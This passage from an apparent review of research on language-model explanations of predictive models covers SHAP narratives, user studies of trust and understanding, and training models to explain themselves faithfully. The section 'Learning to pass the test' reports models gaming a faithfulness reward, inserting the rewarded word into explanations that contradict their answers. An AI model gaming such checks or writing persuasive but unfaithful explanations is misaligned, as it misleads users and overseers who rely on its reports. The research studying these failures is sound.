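The models did much worse when the table looked implausible. The researchers reversed all the signs, so that scoring goals appeared to reduce a team's chance of an award. A model that followed the reversed table would have matched the original signs only about 2% to 4% of the time. The models matched them between 15% and 31% of the time, so they often contradicted the table. In the school data, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had previously failed.

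In this experiment, the "corrections" happened to restore the true scores, but in practice they could hide a fault. If a predictive model really had learned that past failures make a student more likely to pass, its developers would need to know, and a narrative that reversed the sign would lead them to think the model was sound.

Pratama and Tseng found one narrative that reversed the effects of three features. The loan applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The narrative, written by a small model called Phi-2, omitted the size of the loan and listed the applicant's age, income and plans for a venture as reasons for the high risk, although all three had slightly lowered the estimate.

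The researchers suggest that what Phi-2 had learned about credit in training overrode the scores. That might explain its claim about the venture, but not the one about income, since people generally regard a high income as a sign of lower risk. Perhaps Phi-2 treated everything it mentioned as a reason for the "high risk" verdict. One narrative from a weak model doesn't show how often such errors occur. But three simple checks would have caught this one: whether each feature mentioned was in the data supplied, whether its sign was right, and whether the most important feature was mentioned.

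Later systems use the results of such checks to revise the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), the software compares the extracted ranks, signs and values with the SHAP table and sends corrections back to the narrator. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) has a second language model assess each draft and return it for revision.

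Comparing a narrative with its table can't detect errors in the table's scores. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) therefore tests each claim in a draft by querying the predictive model, then labels it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. For the house above, software could change the year of construction from 2003 to 1976 and check whether the predicted price falls. It could not test the remark about maintenance costs, because they are not an input to the model.

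Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried another way to assess such remarks. They measured the probability a language model assigned to each one, expecting unreasonable remarks to be less probable. This worked for 42 of 47 remarks they had altered by hand, but not reliably for narratives based on reversed tables, probably because the models had generated plausible reasons for implausible scores. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

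### What readers liked and what they understood

Martens and colleagues asked lay readers whether the stories XAIstories generated from SHAP scores were convincing interpretations of the predictions. In 66 completed surveys, readers said yes 93.2% of the time. They had seen the features and the story but not the scores, so they couldn't have noticed if a story got a score's sign wrong. Thirty-six data scientists who also saw the scores said yes 77.8% of the time, and five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

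In a pilot study for *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek and colleagues asked 20 people to compare narratives with bar charts. Twelve preferred the narratives, four preferred the charts and four had no preference. Narratives also got higher average ratings on all five reported questions. The gap was largest for whether the explanation was detailed enough (4.17 against 2.99 out of 5) and smallest for whether people understood how the algorithm worked (4.44 against 4.07). The comparison was biased towards the narratives because the researchers had chosen the best ones from an earlier experiment.

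Martens and colleagues also tested objective understanding. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank that used a model to assess loan applicants. Each person did four tasks with a story and four with a SHAP chart, each for a different applicant.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence reason for the assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
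| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Accept or reject the applicant (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The 50-point gap on the first task probably overstates the benefit of the stories, because GPT-4 was told to end each one with a summary, and participants then had to pick out a summary. The second task is better evidence, since participants had to work out what the model would do in a new situation. But each format had only one question of each type, so differences between the applicants could have caused some of the 16-point gap.

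### Adding text to charts

Generated text can also accompany a chart instead of replacing it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from published work, including SHAP plots and heat maps. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the chart as an image. The text explained what the chart showed, how to read it and what it meant in practice.

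Participants rated "I understand how the model works" 3.61 out of 5 on average without the narrative text and 3.96 with it. Their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their ratings rose by similar amounts. The ratings of 63 people in an earlier study, which used explanations by GPT-4o, also rose by similar amounts. Ratings rose most among people who rarely used tools for explaining AI.

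The experiment did not test whether participants understood the charts, could spot the model's errors or relied on it more appropriately. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend such tests for high-stakes uses. Nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with a rise in perceived understanding, but the researchers note that a logical-sounding explanation could produce this pattern by making people think they understand when they don't.

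Some of the text also gave people a separate reason to trust the model. One chart was a heat map of a faulty circuit board. The text beside it explained the colours and added a fact that wasn't in the chart, that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in the original study. Perceived understanding also rose most in this scenario.

A fluent but irrelevant text would be a useful control. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included one, but used language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be. They received the SHAP scores alone, with a narrative about that forecast, or, as the control, with a narrative about a different week.

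| | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| With the right narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| With a narrative about another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The right narrative significantly raised confidence, and the wrong one raised it almost as much, though that increase narrowly missed significance. In a similar experiment in the same paper, adding a narrative to the scores did not significantly raise confidence, so the effect seems small.

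The clearest effect of the narratives was to make the judges worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. When the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs, for example by making past winter consumption unusually low, the judges recognised the resulting forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without a narrative and only 15% of the time with one. These narratives described the scores for the corrupted inputs and presented them as sensible, so a narrative can match its scores and still make a bad prediction look sound.

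Human readers could react differently from language models. Models can already read a table of scores, so they have less to gain from a prose version than a person who finds the table confusing. People might also be more easily swayed by fluent writing, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect.

### Decisions with and without a narrative

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether narratives improve people's decisions. The 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Each saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table describing the person. A quarter saw no explanation, and the others saw one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

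In this experiment, GPT-4o made the predictions itself, directly from the descriptions, and then explained them. The narratives were self-explanations, not based on SHAP scores, and the researchers didn't test whether they were faithful. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for the students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

Each participant made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was right. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and make decisions less accurate.

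Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance, the share of decisions in which people followed the AI, did (p = 0.03). Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. It was also higher with persuasive explanations, but that increase was just short of significant. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The explanations did not noticeably affect how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

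Following a fairly accurate AI more often should make people's decisions slightly more accurate. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and a narrative makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 decisions, they would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, a net gain of 2. The experiment could easily have missed such a small improvement. But the gain would disappear if reliance rose about 2.3 times as much on wrong predictions as on right ones.

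An exploratory analysis suggests that something like this may have happened. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone, and 31% did with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference was not significant. People also took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared.

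### Preference, understanding and better decisions

People's impressions of a narrative can differ from its measured effects. In Martens and colleagues' test with 68 people, 72% preferred the stories to the charts for understanding a prediction quickly. But participants took 10.6% longer to answer with the stories, although this difference was not significant.

The same test suggests that stories can improve understanding without changing decisions. Stories helped people answer questions about the credit model, but people agreed with its lending decisions equally often with either format. The researchers compared people's decisions with the model's, not with whether the applicant repaid the loan, so the test doesn't show whether stories led to better decisions.

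Marusich and colleagues compared decisions with the true outcomes and showed that people can rely more on an AI after reading its explanations without becoming measurably more accurate. But they tested a different kind of narrative and did not test how well people understood the AI, so their result doesn't rule out that stories based on SHAP scores could improve decisions.

Even a story that improves understanding may not improve decisions because, as Chen, Feng and colleagues argued, spotting a model's errors requires knowledge of the task. For example, a story may correctly explain that frequent absences led a model to predict that a student will fail, but the scores the story is based on don't show whether the absences were due to an illness that is now over.

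## Can a model be customised to explain better?

Most of these narratives came from general-purpose models that received a table of scores and some instructions. Developers can also customise a model for explaining by giving it standing instructions that fit its explanations to an audience, fine-tuning it to answer questions about explanations, or training it to describe its own decisions more faithfully. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights.

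Suppose a hospital uses one model to diagnose heart disease and a chatbot to explain the diagnoses. Standing instructions change only the text the chatbot receives before each conversation. Fine-tuning the chatbot changes its weights but not the diagnostic model or its attribution scores, so it can't correct misleading scores. If a single model both makes and explains the diagnoses, training it to explain better changes the weights that produce the diagnoses, so the diagnoses may change too.

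### Instructions for an audience

*XAI for All* (Mavrepis, Makridis and colleagues, 2024) presents x-[plAIn], a custom GPT that explains the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions from the people who customised it. According to a later version of the paper, this customisation changes only the model's behaviour and involves no retraining.

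Under the sixth and final draft of its instructions, x-[plAIn] first asks for the user's field and level of expertise. It tells intermediate users how to read the chart and what to conclude from it, but gives beginners only the conclusions. It also leaves out obvious numbers and text from the chart unless the user asks for them. This shortens the explanation but gives beginners less to check it against.

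The researchers tested x-[plAIn] with a questionnaire based on five published examples:

- a SHAP chart of the factors behind boar taint, an unpleasant smell in some pork
- LIME scores for the words in a text that a fake-news detector had classified
- a heat map of the words that led a classifier to judge a film review negative
- lung X-rays on which Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, had marked the regions that mattered for detecting COVID-19
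- partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one input, used here to choose settings for training a model

For each example, respondents compared a description adapted from the original paper with x-[plAIn]'s answer to the question "What are the top insights from this picture?" Over 80% preferred x-[plAIn]'s descriptions, as did 75% of those who claimed the best understanding of AI outputs. Neither version of the paper gives the number of respondents, so these percentages could come from a sample too small to be reliable.

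Without an objective measure, the questionnaire can show which text people prefer to read, but not what they learned from it. For the film review, for example, x-[plAIn] listed the reviewer's advice to "light a match and burn the tape" among the high-impact phrases, although the heat map did not highlight those words. It explained why the review was negative instead of why the classifier judged it negative. Readers could easily find this convincing and still be wrong about which words influenced the classifier.

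The questionnaire did not properly test how well ChatGPT fits a summary to its audience either, because the researchers left respondents' fields out of the prompts to keep the comparison fair. The result mainly shows that people preferred ChatGPT's summaries to text that researchers had written for other researchers.

### A chatbot for questions about heat maps

A reader may need to ask what the colours on a heat map mean. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVa-1.5, an open model that accepts images and text, to answer such questions about image classifiers. They called the resulting chatbot EMCEE.

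They knew of only one collection of real conversations about AI explanations. It contained 60 conversations with a human expert who had posed as a chatbot, too few for training. They therefore had the model write its own training data:

1. The model writes 2,000 conversations about four methods: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. A penalty discourages it from reusing words from earlier conversations.
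2. A small classifier checks the answers and removes those it judges false. The researchers had trained it on 1,500 statements about machine learning, half of them false. It judged 79.5% of new statements correctly.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining conversations.
4. They repeat the process with the fine-tuned model, for five rounds in all.

Sixty people who had never been involved in research on explainable AI took part in the experiment. Twenty talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVa-1.5, and 20 spent 15 minutes reading the explanations on their own. Each person saw heat maps from only one of the four methods.

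The objective test used three image classifiers with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Participants saw five images that all three had classified identically, with a heat map for each classifier, and had to choose the classifier that would do best on new images. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants took the test before and after the session, and also rated their understanding of the explanations and their trust in them from 1 to 7. The table gives averages over the four methods.

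| Group | Chose the best classifier | Perceived understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alone | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| Talked to LLaVa-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| Talked to EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The comparison with LLaVa-1.5 best shows what the fine-tuning added, because both groups could ask questions. EMCEE's group improved by 21 percentage points and LLaVa's by 8. Results for individual explanation methods are rough because each group had only five people. After talking to EMCEE about Integrated Gradients, people chose correctly 44% of the time, not far above guessing.

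Zhang and colleagues had picked images for which the more accurate classifiers produced more sensible heat maps. A participant could therefore do well by learning what a sensible heat map looks like. That skill would mislead people when a poor classifier produces a sensible-looking map. The researchers acknowledge that heat maps don't always reflect how a classifier works, and say they were testing whether people understood the explanations, not whether the explanations were good.

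### Training on words that change the answer

Training a model to explain itself faithfully requires examples of faithful explanations, and these differ from model to model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, derived them from each model's own behaviour:

1. The model classifies a text, for example "I hate waking up early" as negative.
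2. Software scores each word's effect on the probability of that answer by leave-one-out, with a placeholder in place of the deleted word.
3. The most influential word, here "hate", provides an explanation in three styles. One names the word, another repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and the last replaces it to suggest a different answer ("I love waking up early").
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on 50,000 such explanations in one style. They mix in 10,000 examples from its earlier training so that it doesn't forget other skills.

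They used two versions of Tulu 2, an open model based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights. An explanation passed if the model's answer changed after the edit that the explanation implied. The table shows pass rates for the larger model before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Whether one sentence follows from another | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
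| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases. Many explanations still failed, partly because often no single word decides the answer. On tweets, removing the most influential word changed the larger model's answer only 30% of the time, so a pass rate of 25.5% for naming the word is close to the maximum.

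Some of the improvement carried over to new situations. When the larger model could name as many words as it liked, its pass rate on tweets rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. After training to name words in tweets, it also did 7.2 percentage points better on the sentence task and 4.4 points better on news. Models trained to blank out or replace words mostly didn't improve on new tasks, but training in one style did help with others. For example, a model trained only to name the decisive word in tweets also got better at blanking it out and replacing it.

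Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of task accuracy, but their figures show large losses in some cases. Training the larger model to name words reduced its accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics and from 81.4% to 65.3% on the sentence task. A classifier that has become less sure of its answers may also change them more easily, which would raise the pass rate even if the explanations were no better. This can't account for all the gains, because training to replace words left accuracy on news topics unchanged while the pass rate rose from 4.9% to 41.7%.

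### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Users usually read explanations in prose, not single words. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to mention influential details in ordinary explanations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text, receives a reward for it and becomes more likely to generate text that earns high rewards:

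1. The model answers a question, such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report.
2. The researchers insert a detail and ask again. The detail is either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit".
3. The model writes 16 explanations of its new answer.
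4. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions a detail that changed the answer, or leaves out a detail that didn't. Otherwise, it earns 0.

Half the details in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every detail or none would score only 0.5 on average. The researchers evaluated the result by calculating the correlation between whether a detail had changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If a model mentioned half the details, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that it correctly mentioned or omitted a detail about 83% of the time.

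| Inserted detail and model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion, Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Random word, Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Training on opinions carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, but training on random words hardly did. Training on one kind of detail also barely improved scores on the other, except that Llama's score on random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. In the text, Cheah and colleagues describe this transfer as going from random words to opinions, and take it as a sign that the model had learned a general rule. But in their results table, Llama scored only 0.06 on opinions after training on random words.

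The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which models learned to say yes or no when asked whether a particular detail had changed their answer. Qwen's score on this task rose to 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions, but the fine-tuned models still failed to mention these details in their explanations. This is a problem for users, who often don't know which detail to ask about.

### Training a copy to explain the original

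Another approach leaves the original model unchanged. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original, using experiments on the original to find the correct answers. The questions were about what kind of text activates an internal feature, how the output changes if an activation is replaced with one from another prompt, and how the original's answer changes if a hint is removed.

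The training made a large difference. On questions about removing a hint, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 9% for an untrained copy. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to answer the same questions about Qwen, scored 58%. On questions about replaced activations, the trained Qwen scored 64%, the untrained copy 5% and Llama 54%.

But an explainer didn't have to be a copy to have this advantage over other models. The older Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as a trained copy did (77 against 76 out of 100), while Qwen3-8B scored 70. The researchers suggest that explainers do better when their activations are similar to those of the original. The questions about hints also point to the hint, so a good score doesn't show that the copy would have identified the hint as a cause without that help.

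### Learning to pass the test

Training can also teach a model to satisfy the measure without explaining its answer. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, the question is what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. The model's first answer was to give directions "in an organized fashion". When the researchers changed this option to "in an tutorially organized fashion", the model's answer changed to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model's explanation was that Remy would want to be concise, "without needing to make sure the directions were accurate" or giving them in a "tutorially organized fashion". This earned the full reward because it contained the word "tutorially". But readers can't learn from it that the word changed the answer, and it contradicts the answer it is supposed to explain.

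Cheah and colleagues checked for two simple ways models could game the reward. The models did not copy more of the prompt, which would have made them more likely to include the inserted detail. They did write shorter explanations, particularly when they left the detail out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they also give the reader less context. The researchers also based the reward on which details mattered to the model before training, and didn't update this as the model changed. They didn't measure how much its answers had shifted, so some explanations may fit the old model better than the new one.

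Doi and colleagues checked whether their models had learned a trick by looking at which words they named. A model trained on tweets often named words like "hate" and "can't", but when given news it named words like "Iraq" and "Google", so it had not just memorised a list. It could still have learned to name whichever word is most typical of the label, which would often pass the test without using any information about its own decision.

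Testing a model in a different setting from its training is a stronger check. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), whose method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They trained models on the effects of editing prompts from real conversations, and this also made the models better at predicting the effect of removing a planted hint. On new conversations, however, the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same text.

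Training models to write full explanations worked less well. In tests with planted hints, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights improved from 59% to 68% at judging whether the hint had caused its answer, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. As described earlier, such explanations of real behaviour misled the stronger predictors.

A reward can also depend on whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, as in *Self-CTRL* (2026). An explanation would then earn nothing merely for including the right word. The paper gives "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" as an example of an explanation that is easy to use. If true, it tells an auditor exactly when the model will refuse, although the rule is a poor one. Training that can change the model's behaviour as well as its explanations might therefore create another loophole, because the model could earn a high reward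 by following crude rules that are easy to describe.

### Pleasing the reader

Adapting an explanation to its audience could make it more agreeable but less accurate. None of these studies tested this directly by counting the errors in a neutral explanation and in an adapted version. The indirect evidence includes x-[plAIn]'s account of the film review and Explingo's narratives, which seemed to become less accurate when they imitated a user's style.

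EMCEE's users came to trust the explanations more even though some of the chatbot's answers were false. Three annotators checked a sample of 30 answers and judged 80% to 87% of them factually correct, depending on the type of question. For LLaVa-1.5, the range was 70% to 77%. Participants asked about nine questions per conversation, so a typical EMCEE user probably received one or two false answers. Some of the extra trust was justified, since these users also became better at choosing classifiers, but they had no way of knowing which answers were false.

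## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Most of the tests of trained explanations were automatic, so they don't measure what a person would learn from reading an explanation. A more direct test is to give people the prediction task that Mayne and colleagues gave to language models. Participants see a question and the model's answer, then guess how the model will answer a related question. They guess first without the model's explanation and then with it.

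Participants have to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong. If a cardiologist gives their own diagnosis instead, their response doesn't measure how well they can predict the model.

### Early versions of the test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid several flaws in earlier ones. An explanation of the very answer that people have to predict may give that answer away. If the model is usually right, people can do well by working out the correct answer themselves. And if people can skip hard cases, a method that explains only a few cases well will look better than it is. Their main test had four steps:

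1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, chosen so that always guessing the correct label doesn't work.
3. They study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs again.

In a second test, participants saw an input with its explanation and predicted how the model would classify an edited version.

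In one study, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics made over 2,100 predictions about how classifiers of film reviews and incomes would behave. The study tested five explanation methods. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a typical example raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points. The other 18 comparisons in the two main analyses showed no significant change. About one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance even if no method helped, so the two successes are weak evidence. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

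*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the second test to language models. In its example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

In one study, researchers had language models write follow-up questions to which an explanation might apply. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers discarded questions with no implied answer. On yes-or-no questions about facts, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers matched the implied answers about 80% of the time. The match rate was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanation (about 0.02). But nobody predicted the answers without an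 explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

### More confident, but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included that missing comparison. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and made seven kinds of follow-up question for each. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They first guessed GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions from its original answers alone, then guessed again after seeing its explanations. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote how they reached their guess.

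When participants saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, near the top of the scale, but the accuracy of their guesses rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes a key condition | 36% | 40% |
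| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

When people were given explanations, their accuracy in predicting what the model would do fell for one kind of question and stayed the same for another. The paper calls the human results "modest and uneven", which describes them better than the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models.

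Even the overall gain could be due to chance. The paper reports 100 questions of each kind, or 700 in each round. If the two rounds were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 700), or about 2.6 percentage points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. For a single kind of question, the standard error is 5 to 7 points, so none of the changes in the table can be clearly distinguished from chance.

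This estimate is rough. The real uncertainty could be smaller because participants answered the same questions twice. The gain is about 15 questions, which would be significant in a paired test if fewer than about 60 guesses had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. However, the uncertainty could also be larger, because each participant answered many questions and the guesses were therefore not fully independent. No group saw the questions twice without explanations, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions a second time.

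Explanations may still help people despite this result. By the same rough estimate, an experiment of this size would miss a real gain of 5 points about half the time. Reliably detecting a gain of 2 points would take around 9,000 guesses per round. The rise in confidence, by contrast, was large.

### How the follow-up questions affect the result

Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of question, a far bigger difference than any explanation made. One reason is that the model changes its answer more often for some kinds of question than for others. In Hong and Roth's data, the answer to the follow-up differed from the original answer about half the time when a language model had written the follow-up or when the follow-up changed a key condition. For the other three kinds, it differed 35% to 40% of the time, so someone who always predicted the original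 answer would be right 60% to 65% of the time.

Participants' notes suggest that explanations help when they contain a rule that participants can apply to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether lunch is guaranteed. When a follow-up barely differed from the original question, participants often guessed correctly without an explanation, so having one helped little.

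Explanations often failed to help people predict the model's answer when a follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have the wrong shape and might get damaged. The follow-up question was about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The explanation gives little idea whether GPT-4's answer would change. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly thought this determined GPT-4's answer about police officers.

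How useful the same explanations appear can depend on which questions researchers choose. Chen, Zhong and colleagues kept only questions to which the explanation implied an answer. This is a reasonable way to check whether a model acts as its explanation implies, but it leaves out cases where the explanation doesn't help the reader predict the answer. They suggest that users and developers should decide which follow-up questions matter to them. For a doctor, these might be questions about the next ten patients.

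### Language models as stand-ins for people

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15, compared with 2 points for people.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The models could skip a question, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. Explanations mainly made the models guess more often. In one test, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. With GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning to read, GPT-4.1 attempted 92% of the questions, up from 77%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%.

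If a coin toss had decided the answer whenever GPT-4.1 made no guess, its average gain from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning over all seven kinds of question would have fallen from 16 points to about 7. That is still more than the human gain, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures.

The models' predictions also matched people's on only about 60% of the questions that both answered, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Two people who think carefully may also disagree often, so this figure alone doesn't show that a model is a worse stand-in than another person would be. But the gains also differed by kind of question. Questions with added background facts showed the largest gain for people and the smallest for GPT-4.1, which already did well on them without explanations.

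Chen, Zhong and colleagues had more encouraging results. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. However, GPT-4 was judging whether an explanation implied an answer. This is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting what another model will do, and it leaves less room for hunches about the model.

A language model used as the predictor may also be right without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tests whether such predictions depend mainly on what the predictor already knows about the task. Its predictors sometimes agreed closely with the model under study when they had only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Explicitly asking them to simulate that model generally lowered their scores. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was informative,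 though these results don't prove that predictors ignore explanations. One remedy is to replace the names of the answers with neutral labels, so that the predictor has to learn from the explanation what each label means.

Researchers still use models in place of human participants because models cost less and are faster. Sun, for example, trains a second model, with the same architecture as the model being explained, to predict that model's answers, and uses the second model's accuracy to estimate how useful different explanations would be to people. On Mayne and colleagues' normalised scale, the gain from explanations was about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants, compared with 11% to 37% for Mayne and colleagues' language-model predictors. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

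### Influential sentences or the model's own reasons?

Input attributions and self-explanations are hard to compare because they take such different forms. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth expressed both in words and tested them the same way. The study had no human participants, and GPT-5 mini made the predictions in the main experiment.

The researchers used 1,204 pairs of questions, each about a single Wikipedia passage. A small model answered the first question, and GPT-5 mini predicted its answer to the second. To explain the first answer, the researchers used MExGen to find the most influential parts of the passage and inserted them into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They compared these explanations with the model's reasoning before the answer and the reasons it gave afterwards. The table shows how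 many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons given afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
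| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fixed template worked far better than GPT-4o mini's more fluent version, perhaps because rewriting lost some of the original wording. Adding an influential word to the sentence made the explanation less useful. Adding more sentences raised the average gain from 13.8 points for one sentence to 16.9 for three.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of it was information about the passage. In one case, GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would date the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which any careful reader could have pointed out. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points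 on average, about three-quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama's own answers.

The advantage of reasoning over reasons given afterwards may also be specific to this task. Hong and Roth's January study found no such advantage when language models made the predictions, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no clear difference either. Their questions mostly relied on general knowledge, with no passage that the reasoning could help interpret.

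### Predicting longer texts

Nobody can predict a model's 300-word answer exactly, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested whether an explanation helps to narrow down what the answer will contain. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and gave medical advice, and explained each response. It also split its explanations into points and wrote new inputs that those points should apply to.

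Six student annotators, three for each task, then checked which points appeared in the new inputs and in GPT-4 Turbo's responses to them. The annotators could see the responses, so no person or model predicted anything in advance. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the expected points appeared, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the original response. For medical advice, only 51% to 59% did.

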